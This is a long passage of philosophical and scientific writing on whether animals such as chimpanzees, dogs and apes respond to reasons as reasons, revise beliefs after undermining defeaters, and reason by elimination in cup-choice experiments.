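A jay that expects its food to have spoiled but finds it fresh may wait longer next time before going back for that kind of food. It would have learned from the evidence, but perhaps without any idea that the evidence counted against something it had believed. The philosopher Maria Alvarez wants proof that an animal can have such an idea. In a 2022 essay that Niederl and Virányi discuss, she argued that responding to reasons as reasons takes "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", meaning thought about what one ought to do or what would be good.

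Niederl and Virányi divide her demand into two questions. The first is whether an animal can grasp that a fact favours a response, and the second is what behaviour would entitle us to say so if it can. The second may seem impossible to answer, because an antelope that runs just because of a rustle would look the same to an observer as one that runs because it recognises that the rustle favours running.

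### Evidence about evidence

Melis and Monsó try to answer both questions by looking at how animals give up beliefs. Suppose a woman remembers leaving her phone on the dining table. She looks, sees a bare table and concludes that the phone is not there. What she sees is an overriding defeater, new evidence that her belief is false. Now suppose Amy has told her it is raining, and she then learns that Amy's weather reports are no better than guesses. This is an undermining defeater, which gives her a reason to stop relying on what Amy said but no reason to believe that it is dry.

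A creature only has to take in how things are to respond to an overriding defeater, as the thirsty gazelle does when it hears a rustle. Melis and Monsó think many animals can do this, and that some are also sensitive to how much they know. Great apes double-check where food is when the stakes are high, and rats opt out of a test too difficult for them. On Melis and Monsó's view, an animal can do all this without thinking about its evidence.

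Amy's unreliability, by contrast, is a higher-order reason, meaning one that bears on the weight of another reason. It gives the woman no evidence about the rain, so it can change her mind only by changing how much she relies on Amy's word. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond to such a defeater, an animal would have to identify something as evidence and judge that it was likely to mislead. Following Korsgaard, they take these two abilities to be the core of reflection.

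People usually show these abilities by answering questions. If someone asks Bill why he thinks a rail strike will not go ahead, he can say he heard on the radio that the workers got what they asked for. An animal might show the same abilities by ignoring a source it has found unreliable. This would require it to think about the source, but not about its own beliefs. A test like this suits any subject that cannot explain its conclusions, or whose explanations, like a language model's, may reveal little about how it reached them.

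Melis and Monsó do not think it is enough for an animal to stop following a misleading source. The animal could think "no reward here" each time, get frustrated and lose interest, without forming any view of the source. They would be more impressed if the animal refused to follow that source when they first met again in a new setting, but readily followed another source that had been reliable.

### Whether a creature could do this without reflecting

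Even if animals cannot respond to undermining defeaters, they may still respond to reasons. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann considers an opposing argument that would help McDowell. On this argument, any creature that responds to reasons must be able to respond to undermining defeaters, which requires the concept of belief. Small children and animals presumably lack that concept, so they would not respond to reasons at all.

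Hofmann rejects the first step. He argues that to act rationally, a creature must have some beliefs that rest on good reasons, but it need not be able to find fault with its reasons. It can also drop old beliefs without this ability. For example, Liz hears the doorbell while she is on the phone and believes that someone is at the door. She later stops believing this, because the bell was only a reason to believe that someone was there when it rang. Shahid hears the bell, opens the door and sees nobody, which gives him an overriding defeater, a stronger reason to believe that nobody is there. If Hofmann is right, an antelope that failed every test Melis and Monsó could devise might still respond to reasons without treating them as reasons.

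Hofmann's discussion of the second step poses more of a problem for Melis and Monsó. He imagines a child who has learned to rely on a thermometer, and whose parent tells her to ignore it when a red light is on. He thinks she could hardly understand this without the concept of belief. Without it, she might think the light means the temperature is *not* what the thermometer shows, and so mistake an undermining defeater for an overriding one. But he also thinks that a creature with no concept of a belief or a reason could in principle simply be disposed to stop relying on the thermometer whenever the light is on, and such a creature would respond correctly without assessing anything.

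This counts against the claim that every response to an undermining defeater involves thinking about evidence. Melis and Monsó could answer that the bare disposition covers only one light and one thermometer. If the creature also stopped relying on a thermometer lying in the sun, and stopped following a guide who had been looking the other way, it would be much harder to explain its behaviour by a separate disposition for each case. Experimenters should therefore test how animals respond to several unfamiliar kinds of defeater.

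The child's mistake also suggests measuring how often a dog chooses each of two containers after a person points to one. If the dog treats the pointing as worthless, it should choose each container about half the time. If it takes the pointing as a sign that the food is in the other container, it should nearly always choose the other one. Only in the first case would the dog have treated the pointing as Melis and Monsó's argument requires.

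### Unreliable people and distorting lenses

When Melis and Monsó wrote their paper, they knew of no published experiment designed to test whether animals respond to undermining defeaters, so they relied on studies with other aims. In one, which Takaoka and colleagues published in 2015, a person pointed to whichever of two containers held food, and dogs followed her pointing. In a second phase she sometimes pointed to the empty container, and the dogs still tended to follow. In a third phase she again pointed only to the container with food, but the dogs tended not to follow.

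Takaoka and colleagues ran the experiment again with a new person in the third phase, to check whether the dogs had simply grown tired of it. The dogs tended to follow her. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs may have thought the first person was unreliable but the second was not.

Monkeys may also make such judgements about each other. Vervet monkeys give a "wrr" call when another group appears and a "chutter" during aggressive encounters with other groups. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's "wrr" through a hidden speaker when no other group was there. The others soon paid it little attention, though they still responded to "wrrs" from other monkeys. They also paid less attention to the first monkey's "chutters". Melis and Monsó would have preferred the monkeys to ignore these "chutters" completely, but admit that they did not.

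Chimpanzees can also learn to discount how something looks. Krachun and colleagues (2016) put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee they tested learned to choose the large grape. Some also passed a test with a mirror that made a group of grapes look more numerous, and another with coloured filters that changed the apparent colour of a box. Melis and Monsó think the animals were guided by a thought such as "the grape seems small". If a chimpanzee can distinguish how a grape seems from how it is, it has judged that its own view of the grape is misleading.

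O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) also used lenses. Apes looked into two boxes through windows and chose the one that seemed to hold more food. The experimenters then turned the boxes round to show a second view, which sometimes contradicted the first because of a lens. When the views conflicted, the apes were more likely to look in from above before making their final choice. Five-year-old children also checked more often in this case, but three-year-olds did not, even though they could talk. Melis and Monsó concede that the apes might have done this without thinking about the evidence itself. Similarly, a person who sees two road signs pointing in opposite directions may slow down before forming an opinion of either.

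### What repeated disappointment can explain

Niederl and Virányi sympathise with Melis and Monsó's idea but think that these studies do not support it. They point out that people usually learn that someone is unreliable by seeing them get things wrong, as the woman might if Amy predicted rain on several days that turned out dry. Each dry day is an overriding defeater, and together they give her the undermining one. But an animal that learns in the same way has also been disappointed repeatedly, and the disappointments alone could change its behaviour.

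The dogs had repeatedly gone where the person pointed and found nothing. Niederl and Virányi suggest that this weakened the association between her pointing and food, or made the dogs dislike her. Either would explain why they stopped following her pointing in the third phase. Dogs generally follow pointing, and the new person had never disappointed them, so unsurprisingly they followed the new person's pointing.

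Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal supposedly learns that a source is unreliable through first-hand experience of related overriding defeaters (evidence that a belief is false), its later distrust is no better evidence of reflection than of association. They rely on the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick's principle that we should not endorse one explanation of an animal's behaviour if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to another. They do not claim that association is the correct explanation.

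This is a strong objection to the study of dogs, but it would be weaker if researchers had checked how else the dogs behaved toward the first person. A dog that ignored her pointing but still played with her and took food from her hand would be unlikely to dislike her. If it also ignored her the first time she used another signal, such as looking at a container, a weakened response to her pointing would not explain that. So even when animals learn from first-hand experience, experimenters may still be able to separate the explanations by testing their different predictions.

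The objection works less well for the grapes. Niederl and Virányi suggest that the chimpanzees first chose the grape that looked bigger, received the small one, and learned a simple rule to avoid the bigger-looking grape in the boxes. But chimpanzees are bad at learning rules of this kind, as Sheba was with the candies. Melis and Monsó note that chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials. Putting the food behind lenses would not obviously make the rule easy to learn. Understanding that the lenses changed how the grapes looked would explain why the chimpanzees learned so quickly.

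### Weak and strong clues

The most substantial evidence comes from experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda, reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In most of the experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose, then gave it another clue and let it choose again.

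Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the first two experiments. In the first, the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook a box, and the strong clue was a view of food through a glass pane. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box, and a rattle was now the strong clue. The weak clue came first on some trials and second on others. Other trials had just one clue and one choice, so the chimpanzees could not tell in advance whether their first choice would count.

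*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, reports that in both experiments the 15 chimpanzees were much more likely to change their choice when the weak clue came first (p < .001).

Schleihauf and colleagues compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. Projeto GAP describes it as Bayesian, which means that it updates the probability of each possibility according to how well that possibility predicts the evidence. For boxes A and B, with food in exactly one of them, the rule is:

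new odds on A = old odds on A × (probability of the clue if the food is in A ÷ probability of the clue if it is in B)

Suppose a chimpanzee has no idea whether the food is in A or B, so the odds are 1 to 1. A rattle from A is, say, three times as likely if A has the food, so the odds on A become 3 to 1, or 75%. The chimpanzee chooses A. Then it sees what looks like apple behind the glass in B, which is, say, twelve times as likely if B has the food. The odds on A are now 3 to 12, or 20%, and the chimpanzee should switch to B.

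If the same clues come in the other order, the glimpse of apple makes B about 92% likely. The rattle from A then lowers this to 80%, so the chimpanzee should stay with B. The final probabilities are the same in both orders, but the chimpanzee should change its mind only in the first. The results don't fit a rule of always following the latest clue, which would make the chimpanzee switch in both orders, or a rule of never switching.

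These results do not show that the chimpanzees thought about the clues. The sight of apple might simply attract a chimpanzee more than a rattle does, and a rattle more than crumbs. An animal that went to whichever box attracted it more would make the same choices as the model. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass this test.

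### Three boxes and a second rattle

In the third experiment, the chimpanzees had a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another and none for a third. The experimenters then took away the box with the strong clue. According to Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the chimpanzees consistently chose the box with the weak clue. Engelmann takes this to show that they had considered both clues, rather than just settling on the best box and ignoring the others.

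This rules out the idea that they remembered only their first choice. But if each clue just made a box more attractive to an animal, it would also go to its second choice when its first disappeared. Similarly, a person whose favourite dish has run out can order her second favourite without having thought about why she likes it.

The fourth experiment tested whether the chimpanzees could tell new evidence from old. After they had received a weak clue for one box and a strong clue for the other, the experimenter added a further clue for the weakly supported box. Sometimes she shook that box again, and sometimes the chimpanzees heard a second piece of food drop into it. They were more likely to switch to that box when they heard the second piece of food. If they had simply been adding up rattles, the repeated rattle would also have made them more likely to switch.

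There are two simpler explanations. A repeated sound may lose some of its effect on an animal, as repeated sights do in the computer model of the bee's brain. The second piece of food was a new clue, but it also meant that the box might hold two pieces instead of one. Luntz (2025), in *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?*, describes what seems to be the same experiment as a choice between strong evidence of one treat and weak evidence of two. If the chimpanzees were gambling on a larger prize, their choices do not show that they distinguished new evidence from old. A better test would add a new clue that did not suggest extra food, such as crumbs beside the box.

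### The stone in the box

Engelmann and his colleagues did not expect the chimpanzees to pass the fifth experiment, which tested whether they would respond to an undermining defeater. In the version Krywko describes, a chimpanzee heard a rattle from one box and saw a trail of peanuts leading to another. It chose the box that had rattled. The experimenter then took a stone out of that box, and the chimpanzee switched to the other one.

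*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes control trials in which the experimenter revealed a leaf instead of a stone. A leaf could not have made the noise, so the rattle was still good evidence of food. In a visual version, the chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, as a control, a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (p < .001). The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between the sound and visual versions.

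Reported success rates vary a little. Krywko reports that 20 chimpanzees followed the evidence about 80% of the time. Engelmann said that about 18 of them individually showed the expected pattern. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* puts the groups at 15 to 23 animals, depending on the experiment. According to Luntz, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, which would be 67 to 75% of the time.

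The Bayesian model can also account for the stone. If the rattle is again three times as likely when the food is in A, and the peanut trail is twice as likely when the food is in B, the odds on A are 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. But a stone in A would rattle wherever the food was. Once the chimpanzee sees the stone, the rattle no longer favours A, though the stone itself is not evidence for B. Only the trail still favours either location, so the odds on A fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

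In a note, Niederl and Virányi question this experiment, suggesting that the chimpanzees received evidence that overrode what they already had rather than merely casting doubt on it. This could be so if a chimpanzee expects each box to contain only one thing. A stone in A would then mean that there is no food in A, and the chimpanzee should switch because it has learned where the food is *not*. Whether the stone overrides or undermines a belief also depends on the belief. The stone is evidence against the belief that food made the noise, but it may only remove the support for the belief that there is food in the box.

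An experiment without the peanut trail, leaving the rattle as the only clue, could help decide between these possibilities. If the stone merely undermined the rattle as evidence, the chimpanzee would have no reason to prefer either box and should choose each about half the time. If the chimpanzee took the stone to mean that A had no food, it should nearly always choose B.

The Acquisition Problem is less serious here than in the study of dogs. The dogs had to learn that a person was unreliable by following her and finding nothing, whereas a chimpanzee could learn that a rattle was misleading from seeing one stone, before it had opened the wrong box. The chimpanzee might still have learned over several trials that a stone in one box goes with food in the other. The best way to rule this out would be to look at what each chimpanzee did the first time it saw the stone.

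The leaf also counts against another associative explanation, that the chimpanzees avoided a box because something disappointing had come out of it. A leaf is also a poor substitute for apple. Chimpanzees do eat leaves, so they may find a leaf less disappointing than a stone, and a soft piece of cloth would have been a better control. But the researchers found the same pattern with the picture and the clear screen. The chimpanzees probably connected the new discovery with the clue they had relied on. Cathal O'Madagain, who did not take part in the research, similarly told Live Science that he thought the fifth experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the original evidence.

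The most serious remaining doubt is whether the chimpanzees thought of the noise as evidence. A chimpanzee might think only that the stone made the noise, which is a thought about the noise's cause, not about whether the noise was good evidence. It could make all the changes in the Bayesian example by keeping track of what was in the boxes and what could make them rattle. We can use the model to work out which choice the clues favour, but not whether the chimpanzee represents them *as* clues.

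Schleihauf and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being really aware of why one holds certain beliefs. This sounds more like Hofmann's kind of reflection, which involves beliefs about one's own beliefs, than the simpler judgement about a source that Melis and Monsó have in mind. Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* also quotes her as saying that the chimpanzees understood that they had been misled. Davidson would ask whether the chimpanzees had any idea of having been wrong, or only a better idea of where the food was, and the experiment does not settle this.

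But we should be careful about demanding more. A woman asked why she had lost interest in the first box would probably say, "It was only a stone." She would mention the cause of the noise, not the relation between evidence and belief, and nobody would conclude that she had failed to respond to a reason as a reason. Niederl and Virányi's definition requires only a competent attraction to the response that the facts favour. If a chimpanzee's attraction to a box rises and falls with the evidence, even when the evidence is of a new kind, it seems to satisfy that definition. McDowell would still want to know whether the chimpanzee could step back and ask if it *should* be drawn to the box.

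Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition at Johns Hopkins University, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the results suggest a rather complex awareness. He leaves open what the chimpanzees' thoughts are like, but suggests they may think mainly in pictures. Picturing a stone hitting the side of a box would be enough for a chimpanzee to explain the noise. It is less clear how a picture could represent the noise as a poor reason for expecting apple.

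### Partners, dogs and pigs

The 2026 talk added an experiment on whether chimpanzees take account of how much others know. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose a location, with or without evidence, and then saw a competitor choose the opposite one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, but not always what that evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none.

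The competitor's evidence is a higher-order reason, because it affects how much weight the competitor's choice deserves and doesn't directly show where the food is. However, the statistical result is much weaker than those of the earlier experiments (p = .043), and a chimpanzee could get the same result by following anyone who has just looked into a box, unless it has looked into one itself. Engelmann told Krywko that the chimpanzees seemed more rational than people in this respect, since people often follow others who know no better. Schleihauf thinks that human reasoning differs because people also discuss their beliefs with one another, and she told Scientific American, "We give and ask for reasons." Brandom would agree, though he would not accept that the chimpanzees had beliefs to revise.

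Attempts to find the same ability in other animals have been less successful. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) showed 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs two informants, one of whom reliably indicated where a reward was. The informants twice changed the action they used, to test whether the subjects would carry over what they had learned about each informant. None of the three groups was more willing to follow the reliable informant than the unreliable one.

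The children failed too, which matters because all three groups were tested on much the same problem. They followed the informants less in later trials, which Blakey and colleagues think could be a response to an undermining defeater or just to uncertainty. But the children became wary of all the informants, so they had not worked out which ones to distrust.

The task may also have been too hard. In a related study from Melis's research project, adults consistently preferred a reliable informant when they received strong feedback about who was right, but not when the feedback was weak. If adults can fail to notice that a source is unreliable, dogs and pigs may have failed for the same reason, and might still be able to respond to unreliability once they noticed it. The study also suggested that discovering an undermining defeater and responding to it are different abilities. The stone may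 have been easier for the chimpanzees because it revealed the problem at once.

Engelmann's team is now repeating the chimpanzee experiments with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and young children, according to 404 Media. Engelmann told Krywko that he expects only chimpanzees, and perhaps bonobos, to pass the fourth and fifth experiments. The results with children should be especially useful, because the researchers can see whether children pass before or after they can explain their choices.

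### Watching others, and hiding in a tunnel

Niederl and Virányi propose two kinds of experiment that would avoid the Acquisition Problem. In the first, an animal would learn that a source was unreliable without being disappointed by it. People can learn this from what others say. If a friend says that Amy is hopeless at predicting the weather, the woman can stop relying on Amy's forecasts before one leaves her wet. She could also learn it without words, by watching how her friend reacts when Amy predicts rain. Similarly, a dog might see another dog ignore a person's pointing, and then ignore that person the first time she pointed for it.

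This would remove one kind of association but might introduce another. Young monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching frightened adults, without needing to work out what the adults know. A dog might likewise pick up another dog's wariness of a person. To test for this, experimenters could check whether the dog was wary of the person in general or had only stopped relying on her pointing.

Niederl and Virányi think their second proposal is more promising. An animal can reach food through either of two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque but otherwise the same. That difference alone gives it no reason to prefer either. But if a competitor is watching, the fact that one tunnel is opaque becomes a reason to use it. The animal would learn separately that there is food at the end of the tunnels, that one of them is opaque, and that the experimenter competes with it for food. Then it would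 face all three facts together for the first time, so it could not have learned from experience which tunnel to choose. Niederl and his colleagues have worked out a version of this experiment for dogs.

Two existing studies come close. Melis and Monsó describe an experiment by Karg and colleagues (2015), who let chimpanzees find out for themselves that one of two lids was see-through, though both looked the same from outside. When a human competitor was present, the chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under the opaque lid. They had learned about the lids by looking through them, not by being caught. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) let dogs explore a place with two plates, only one of which was in a human's line of sight. Later, when the dogs could hear the human nearby but not see her, they took forbidden food from the plate she could not see.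 But dogs that live with people have often had the chance to learn when they can get away with stealing, and the tunnel experiment would have to rule out that explanation.

If a dog chose the opaque tunnel on its first attempt, association would be a poor explanation, because the dog would have combined three things it had learned separately. But it might have thought only about the tunnels and the competitor, for example that the competitor would not see it in the opaque one. Niederl and Virányi count the competitor's presence as a higher-order reason because it changes whether the tunnel's opacity favours using it. By that standard, the fact that a lion is asleep is also a higher-order reason, because it changes how strongly the lion's presence favours running. An antelope that grazes near a sleeping lion would then be responding to a higher-order reason, but Alvarez would have little reason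 to accept that it was thinking about what it ought to do.

An unreliable informant is a better test in this respect. A sleeping lion is less dangerous, which is enough to explain why the antelope stays. But a dog that learns a person's pointing is worthless learns nothing from this about where the food is. If the dog stops relying on her even though she has never disappointed it and it has not caught another dog's wariness, it is hard to see what could have changed except how much it counts her pointing as evidence.

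## Whether logical inference needs language

When the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island saw a stone come out of one box and turned to the other, they may simply have worked by elimination: the food was in one of the two boxes, it was not in this one, so it was in the other. Philosophers have argued for over two thousand years about whether an animal without words can reason like this, usually with a dog as the example. In a story that the ancient writer Sextus Empiricus credits to the Stoic logician Chrysippus, a dog chasing its prey reaches a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs two of the paths, smells nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing.

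If the dog is reasoning, its reasoning has the form that logicians call the disjunctive syllogism. With two options instead of three, it goes:

1. A or B.
2. Not A.
3. So B.

Aberdein (2008), in *Logic for dogs*, finds that people have drawn four different morals from the story, including that dogs are as clever as we are and that using logic is nothing special. At a debate before King James in Cambridge in 1615, John Preston defended the dog's logic, saying that a hound "smells out the minor with his nose", the minor being the premise that the hare did not go this way. According to Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, Chrysippus himself eventually decided that the dog was using some simpler strategy.

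### What else the dog might be doing

The dog might only be avoiding paths with no scent. It would then take the third path because that is the one left, without expecting to find the rabbit there.

The dog might also have three separate thoughts: maybe the rabbit took the first path, maybe it took the second, and maybe it took the third. Sniffing rules out two of them. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, call the version with two places "maybe A, maybe B". An animal that thinks this way does not connect the possibilities, so learning that A is empty makes it no more confident about B.

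A third explanation does connect them. Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, draws on robotics to argue that the dog could be updating probabilities on a mental map. Suppose the rabbit is equally likely to have taken any of the paths, and the dog misses one scent in ten. If the dog sniffs two paths and smells nothing, the third is ten times as likely as either of the others, or about 83% likely. The dog should run down it but could still be wrong, whereas the conclusion of a deduction cannot be false if the premises are true.

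Updating resembles logical inference in some ways. If the dog's nose never failed, the same calculation would make the third path certain. And a map on which the probabilities always add up to 100% treats the paths as alternatives. But the map has no separate part that means "or" and could be used in thoughts about other things.

### Bermúdez: absence without "not"

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), tried to explain how an animal could reason by elimination without the concepts "or" and "not". He replaced "not" with pairs of contrary states, such as present and absent. An antelope can think that a lion is absent from the waterhole without thinking that it is *not* the case that the lion is there. This thought is about the lion and the waterhole, as is the thought that the lion is present. If the antelope also expects the lion to be in the reeds whenever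 it is absent from the waterhole, it can conclude that the lion is in the reeds. Bermúdez treated such expectations as a grasp of how things in the world depend on one another, not of logic.

Contraries can replace negation only in some cases. "Absent" is a good substitute for "not present", but no single contrary can replace "not red", because something that isn't red could be any other colour.

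Bermúdez also argued for a limit on what animals can think. In his view, someone who reasons with "or" in the full sense considers how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, and so thinks about thoughts. To do this consciously, she must represent the thoughts in a form she is aware of. Pictures and maps do not show the parts of a thought on which an inference depends. An inner code of the kind Fodor proposed has such parts, but nobody is aware of its sentences. Bermúdez concluded that thinking about thoughts requires the sentences of a public language.

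The first step of Bermúdez's argument is the weakest. Suppose a child searching for a toy says "It's in the box or under the bed", looks in the box and then goes to the bed. She has reasoned with "or", but she was thinking about a toy and some furniture, not about whether her thoughts were true. If she can use "or" without thinking about thoughts, an animal with a suitable inner code might use its equivalent in the same way. Bermúdez's argument would still apply to an animal that checks whether an inference is good.

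### Two cups

In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, Call (2004) tested 30 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans on a version of the dog's problem. He hid food in one of two cups. On the crucial trials, he either showed the apes only the empty cup or shook only that cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the other cup, though they had not seen or heard any food. Control tests showed that they were not just drawn to noisy cups.

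Later experiments make it unlikely that apes only avoid a cup they have seen to be empty. In one, as Engelmann and colleagues describe it, chimpanzees watched someone hide an apple in one cup and a banana in another. They then saw food that had come from one of the cups, say the apple, and reliably went to the cup with the banana, although nobody had shown them an empty cup.

The "maybe A, maybe B" explanation is harder to rule out. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) adapted Call's task for infants in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*. They think the task gives better evidence of "not" than of "or". A child may look in the second cup only because it is the one place left.

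### Four cups

Mody and Carey therefore used two pairs of cups. They hid one sticker in each pair, then showed a child that one cup was empty. Its partner must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance of containing one. A child who reasons by elimination should pick the partner. A child who merely avoids the empty cup, or who thinks "maybe" about each cup separately, should pick any of the remaining three. Children aged three and older picked the partner more often than chance. Children aged two and a half did not, though they could solve the task with two cups.

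In a later version, the experimenter removes a sticker from one cup. The other cup in that pair must now be empty, so the child should choose from the other pair. This requires the child to understand that the sticker could not have been in both cups.

Engelmann and colleagues gave these tasks to chimpanzees at Ngamba Island. With two cups, 16 chimpanzees chose correctly on 95% of trials. With three cups, one piece of apple was in a cup that stood alone and another was in one of two paired cups. The chimpanzees chose the single cup only about half the time. Thirteen of them went on to a task with four cups in two pairs. When one cup turned out to be empty, they chose its partner on 48% of trials. When the four cups had formed a single group, they chose that same cup on only 29% of trials, so they must have taken some account of the pairs.

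The table compares these results with the rates for children that Engelmann and colleagues report from other studies. It also gives the rates expected from choosing at random and from a strategy that Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in 2020. Perfect reasoning would give 100% in every row.

| Correct choice | Random choice | Leahy and Carey's strategy | Chimpanzees | Age 2½ | Age 3 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
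| Three cups: the single cup | 33% | 50% | 51% | 47% | 60% | – |
| Four cups, one shown empty: its partner | 33% | 50% | 48% | 72% | 76% | 82% |
| Four cups, food removed from one: the other pair | 67% | nearly 100% | 85% | 54% | 60% | 98% |

(For the task with an empty cup, Mody and Carey's own rates were lower: 58% at three and 76% at five.)

Leahy and Carey suggested that young children and animals guess where each piece of food is and treat the guess as a fact, rather than as one of several possibilities. On this account, a chimpanzee that has guessed wrongly about the first pair corrects its guess when it sees the empty cup. It then believes that one particular cup in each pair has food, so it chooses each pair 50% of the time. If the experimenter removes the food from one pair, the chimpanzee believes there is food only in the other pair, and goes there.

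The chimpanzees fit this proposal surprisingly well, but the youngest children, for whom Leahy and Carey developed it, fit it badly. Under the proposal, they should have moved to the other pair almost every time the sticker was gone, but they did so less often than chance. Perhaps they wanted to look again where they had just seen a sticker.

### Baboons, a parrot and an orangutan

In *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys*, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues let olive baboons search for themselves, choosing one of four cups and then one of the remaining three. Only four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. After opening an empty cup, three of those four chose the other cup in its pair more often than chance would predict. When they had found food in the first cup, their next choice was no better than chance. A habit of trying the neighbouring cup would explain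 the first result but not the second, because it would have kept them near the first cup after they found food as well.

In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018), Irene Pepperberg and colleagues report much better results with a grey parrot called Griffin, who outperformed both great apes and preschool children on such tasks. But it is hard to tell from Griffin whether logic needs language, because Pepperberg's team had spent years teaching him to use English words for objects and colours. These words are nothing like a full language, but they may have given him practice with symbols, and symbols helped the chimpanzee Sheba in the candy task.

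An orangutan provides a case without words. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, tested 19 apes of all four great ape species at Twycross Zoo in England. When the apes made both choices themselves, a five-year-old female orangutan switched to the other pair of cups on about 90% of trials after finding food, but on only 8% after finding an empty cup. She did this from the first session, so she does not seem to have learned it gradually.

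The orangutan could have been following a simple rule: leave a pair after finding food, and stay after finding none. To test this, Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair, so that an ape that found food should stay. Her first choices on these trials were all correct, which means she had watched where the food went. But she sometimes moved to the empty pair for her second choice, as the rule would have led her to do. The apes as a group also stopped choosing well on the ordinary trials mixed in with the new ones. Jones and Call conclude that the evidence does not show apes applying the inference flexibly, though they add that the variety of trials may have overloaded them. The apes had to follow two pieces of food through four cups for a small piece of sweet potato, and a person with little at stake might also fall back on a rule.

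### Betting on a guess

Jones and Call had already tried an easier method in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024). A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which hid a grape. Before revealing what was in the chosen cup, the experimenter offered half a grape instead. Nine chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen where the whole grape went, but on about 53% when a screen had blocked their view. If they had treated their guess as a fact, as Leahy and Carey proposed, the screen should have made no difference. A guess between two cups is worth half a grape on average, so taking the offer about half the time was reasonable.

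The experimenter then showed the chimpanzee what was in the cup it had not chosen before offering the half grape. In the final version of this test, the chimpanzees took the half grape on about 13% of trials if the other cup was empty, and on about 71% if the other cup held the grape. Six of the nine chimpanzees individually adjusted their choices reliably. An animal that thought "maybe A" and "maybe B" without connecting them would have had no reason to change its mind about the cup it had chosen.

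Jones and Call conclude from this that solving a disjunctive syllogism does not require language. They are right if solving it means making the choices that fit its conclusion. They admit that the chimpanzees may have adjusted their estimate of what was probably in their cup instead of deducing what was in it.

Other experiments test whether chimpanzees prepare for two outcomes at once. In one that Jones and Call describe, chimpanzees looking for food in two containers kept access to both, but only if they had not seen where the food went. Researchers have also dropped food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it could fall out of either side. In the original version, most apes and two-year-olds covered only one opening, whereas four-year-olds usually covered both. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, notes doubts about whether this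 test is fair and cites a later study in which at least two chimpanzees succeeded. An animal that covers both openings seems to allow for both outcomes, though it may not be using the concept "or".

### Whether failure shows a lack of logic

Melis thinks that psychologists have asked too much of the chimpanzees by expecting anyone who deduces something to be certain of it. Logic concerns which propositions follow from which, whether or not anybody notices, while reasoning is what people do when they change their minds. Students who fail a logic exam can still work out that if one pocket is empty, their keys are in the other. People can also deduce something correctly and still feel unsure of it, as often happens with a long proof.

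On this view, the three-cup task is an especially poor test because it leaves nothing to eliminate. The chimpanzee knows that the single cup contains food and has to compare probabilities to see that each of the other cups is less likely to contain any. Melis's objection has less force against the four-cup version, where elimination does identify the best choice, but that version also requires the chimpanzee to remember more.

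People's uneven results on Wason's card task suggest that they do not reason by logical form alone either. Most adults would also fail a standard that required animals to reason without any help from the subject matter.

Philosophers who think that only humans infer may have a different requirement in mind, that the thinker take her premises to support her conclusion. Boghossian made this a condition of inference, though Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 why it is hard to state. Suppose that an ape that believes "A or B" and "not A" must also believe that these two support "B" before it can infer "B". That belief looks like a further premise, so the ape must also believe that all three support "B", and so on without end. Melis proposes that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a feeling of rightness, of the kind that makes people confident of an answer before they have checked it.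 Animals seem to have something similar, since some decline a test when the answer is unclear.

A feeling would stop the regress, and an ape could have that feeling without words. But the feeling would be the same whatever the premises were, so the ape could not learn from it which thoughts support which. McDowell could say that the ape merely feels comfortable going from one thought to the next. He would then have to explain, without restarting Carroll's regress, what more a person has when she sees at once that her keys must be in the other pocket.

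### Infants before speech

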